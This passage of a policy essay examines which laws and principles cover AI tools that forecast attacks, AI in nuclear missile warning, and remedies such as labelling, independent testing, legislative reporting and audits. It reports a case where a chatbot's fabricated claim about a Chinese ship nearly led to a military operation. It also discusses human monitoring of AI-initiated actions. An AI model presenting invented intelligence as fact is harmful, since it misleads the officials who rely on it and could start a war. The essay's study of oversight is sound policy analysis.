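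### Which rules reach a forecasting tool?

The Charter applies to a decision to use force, whatever software the decision-makers consulted. Few of the more detailed rules on AI cover forecasts.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that forecasts attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Yes, within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, in the EU | Not if its use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
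| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it | Not in matters of national defence |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | No | Yes, with all other military AI |
| US political declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Yes, including tools that support decisions |

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This does not cover a model that only shows a general where an attack is likely, because such a model is not a weapon. The directive also leaves out autonomous cyber tools. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive requires technologies that the relevant staff can understand and audit, which would also be a sensible rule for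 forecasts.

The wording of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may already have changed. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to a Bloomberg story that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

Forecasting may also become harder to separate from military action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.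 But if a forecast of an attack automatically assigned aircraft to a target, the people monitoring the system would have to notice an error and intervene in time, whereas today a person has to initiate each action.

The military exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on what a model is used for. An aid office that used a defence ministry's conflict model to plan food deliveries could not rely on the exemption. The office would still have few duties, because the Act places its heaviest requirements on a list of high-risk uses, which does not include forecasting wars.

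ODNI's standards still require American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, whether or not they used AI. In October 2024 the Biden administration also barred agencies from issuing intelligence based solely on AI output without warning readers. The word "solely" left a large gap, because the analyst who wrote the false report on the Chinese ship could have argued that the chatbot had drawn on genuine intercepts. It is also unclear whether the rule still applied when the analyst wrote the report.

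The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 focuses on widening access, including access to AI models at every classification level. When CNN's story about the ship appeared, there was still no common standard for verifying AI output, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii had issued a statement on the case, according to Hindustan Times. An order to verify AI-generated claims before an operation would not conflict with the strategy, but it would slow some users down.

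Britain and NATO have principles for military AI that apply to more than weapons. NATO's date from 2021 and include lawfulness, accountability and traceability. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024. That year, Hughes and colleagues also recommended training and guidance for officials who use AI-assisted intelligence. The deputy prime minister promised to "carefully consider" their findings, according to the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. The promise was welcome but created no duty for ministers who receive forecasts.

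International commitments are similarly loose. The General Assembly's resolution stresses human judgement and control over the use of force. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) describes a US initiative that other countries can endorse without legal obligation. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the countries attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Voluntary principles can still help allies agree on procedures, but they give no assurance about how a rival will use a forecast.

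### Nuclear warning

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. These commitments are valuable, but they cover only the decision and its execution. A president could keep full control of the weapons and still act on a false warning, as Soviet leaders could have done when they were receiving RYaN's scores.

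Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sets out the case for using AI in missile warning itself. American systems already detect and track possible missiles semi-automatically, but people have to interpret the results within minutes. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Detecting faults could make a real difference, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

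Suppose the sensors produce 1,000 false tracks a year, and a filter removes 99% of them without removing any genuine ones. Operators then have ten false alarms a year to examine instead of 1,000, so they can check each one more carefully. But if a real attack came once in 1,000 years, the filter would pass 10,000 false alarms for every genuine one. An operator who trusted an alarm because the software had "verified" it would almost always be wrong.

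The filter might also remove a genuine missile, particularly a new type with an unfamiliar heat signature. Developers can test the filter on ordinary missile launches, but they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack. A country can limit the harm from a missed warning by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as those on submarines. It then has less reason to launch before it is sure it is under attack.

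Agahi mainly objects that recognising a missile is easier than understanding why somebody launched it. Software might correctly identify a rocket but fail to recognise that the launch was a test or an accident. In 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding nearby. Roscini recalls that the officer was not convinced a war had begun, and wonders whether an AI system would have advised the same restraint.

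In nuclear warning, AI is therefore best limited to finding faulty sensors, removing obvious false tracks and showing operators the data behind an alarm. Using it to estimate the enemy's intentions is much riskier, because nobody could test the estimates on real nuclear attacks. The United States and China could usefully add to their commitment a rule that no AI assessment may serve as the only confirmation of an attack.

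### Comparing the remedies

Labelling AI-derived intelligence is probably the easiest remedy. In the case of the ship, officials stopped the operation after finding out that AI had generated the claim, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. A label might have led them to ask for the evidence before aircraft took off. But if nearly every report eventually involves AI, readers will learn very little from a general label. A better label would state what the software did, since a chatbot that corrected the spelling creates far less risk than one that identified the cargo. The label should also stay attached to the claim in later reports and forecasts, so that nobody mistakes copies for independent confirmation.

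Independent testing could find weak tools before anybody depends on them, but it can measure false alarms more easily than missed attacks. If a tester ran the satellite software on 50 comparable borders for two months, she would expect about five false alarms in 100 border-months, enough for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. But with attacks in 0.4% of months, she would need almost 17 years to observe 40 attacks and measure how many the software missed. Testers can use past cases to fill the gap, though a language model's training data may already include their outcomes.

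Testing also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. Roscini cites reports that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza, was wrong in about 10% of cases during testing. The military then used it with limited human supervision. Agencies should decide in advance what error rate they will accept for each use and retest when a supplier changes the model.

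Legislatures can set such limits, but they usually learn about a use of force too late to stop it. President Trump reported the strikes on Iran to Congress on 2 March 2026, two days after they began, and the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260302A* (2026) records no classified annex. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them, but this does not help in judging a warning that ministers must act on the next day. Legislatures are better able to oversee agencies' routine practice. A committee could require agencies to report every year how many AI-assisted warnings they issued, withdrew and acted on. It would also need access to the current rules, since the latest publicly available version of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018.

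Suppliers can impose conditions more quickly. Engadget reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon reached a deal with the Pentagon in May. A company can keep its own product out of some uses, but it cannot set a general rule while the government has other suppliers. A ban on autonomous weapons also would not have prevented the ship report, because the analyst was asking a chatbot a question. It is also fair to object on democratic grounds that voters did not choose the executives who write company terms. Such terms are easiest to defend as a temporary safeguard where the law does not cover a use, or when the company knows that its model is too unreliable for a task.

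An audit after the event can establish who knew what if the agency has kept the records it also needs for checking its reviewers. These records would also help a state show that it acted on the evidence available at the time. The Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Such an inquiry should be able to determine whether the fault lay in the data, the software or the decision. Officials should have to explain their decisions even when the software was wrong.

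Inquiries after disasters overlook false alarms, so auditors should also examine a random sample of ordinary warnings, including those that officials dismissed. Audits cannot undo harm, but people may check a report more carefully if they know that someone may later ask how they checked it.

Labels and audit records should come first, because they cost little and most of the other remedies depend on them. Testers need to know which tools analysts use, and legislators cannot count AI-assisted warnings that nobody has labelled. A commander should also need confirmation from a source that the same model has not processed before making a decision that could start a war.

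### Would stricter rules cost too much speed?

The strongest argument against such rules is that a rival may not follow them. The Pentagon's revised doctrine warns that faster warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If one side's software can find a target and recommend a strike in seconds while the other side waits for a committee to approve one, the slower side may lose forces it could have saved.

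This argument is convincing when an attack has already begun. Israel's Iron Dome uses automation to help decide which incoming rockets to intercept, and a long review would defeat its purpose. A cyber attack may also spread too quickly for a person to approve each defensive step. In these cases the rules should be settled beforehand, with strict limits on what the software may do. Blocking hostile traffic on one's own network is much less risky than disabling computers in another country. If both sides allowed their software to counter-attack, a conflict could start before any official knew about it.

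The argument is much weaker for forecasts that look weeks or months ahead. Software can attach a label and save a record almost instantly, and testing happens before the crisis. Only checks on individual warnings use up lead time. Officials can match those checks to the decision, requiring none to move a satellite but independent evidence for a first strike. The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

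Speed also has less value when the information is wrong. If the false report on the Chinese ship had moved faster, an armed party might have boarded before anyone checked the report. A rival that skips such checks may act sooner, but it will also make more mistakes of this kind. That gives the other side more reason to keep a person available who can recognise a mistake and hold back.
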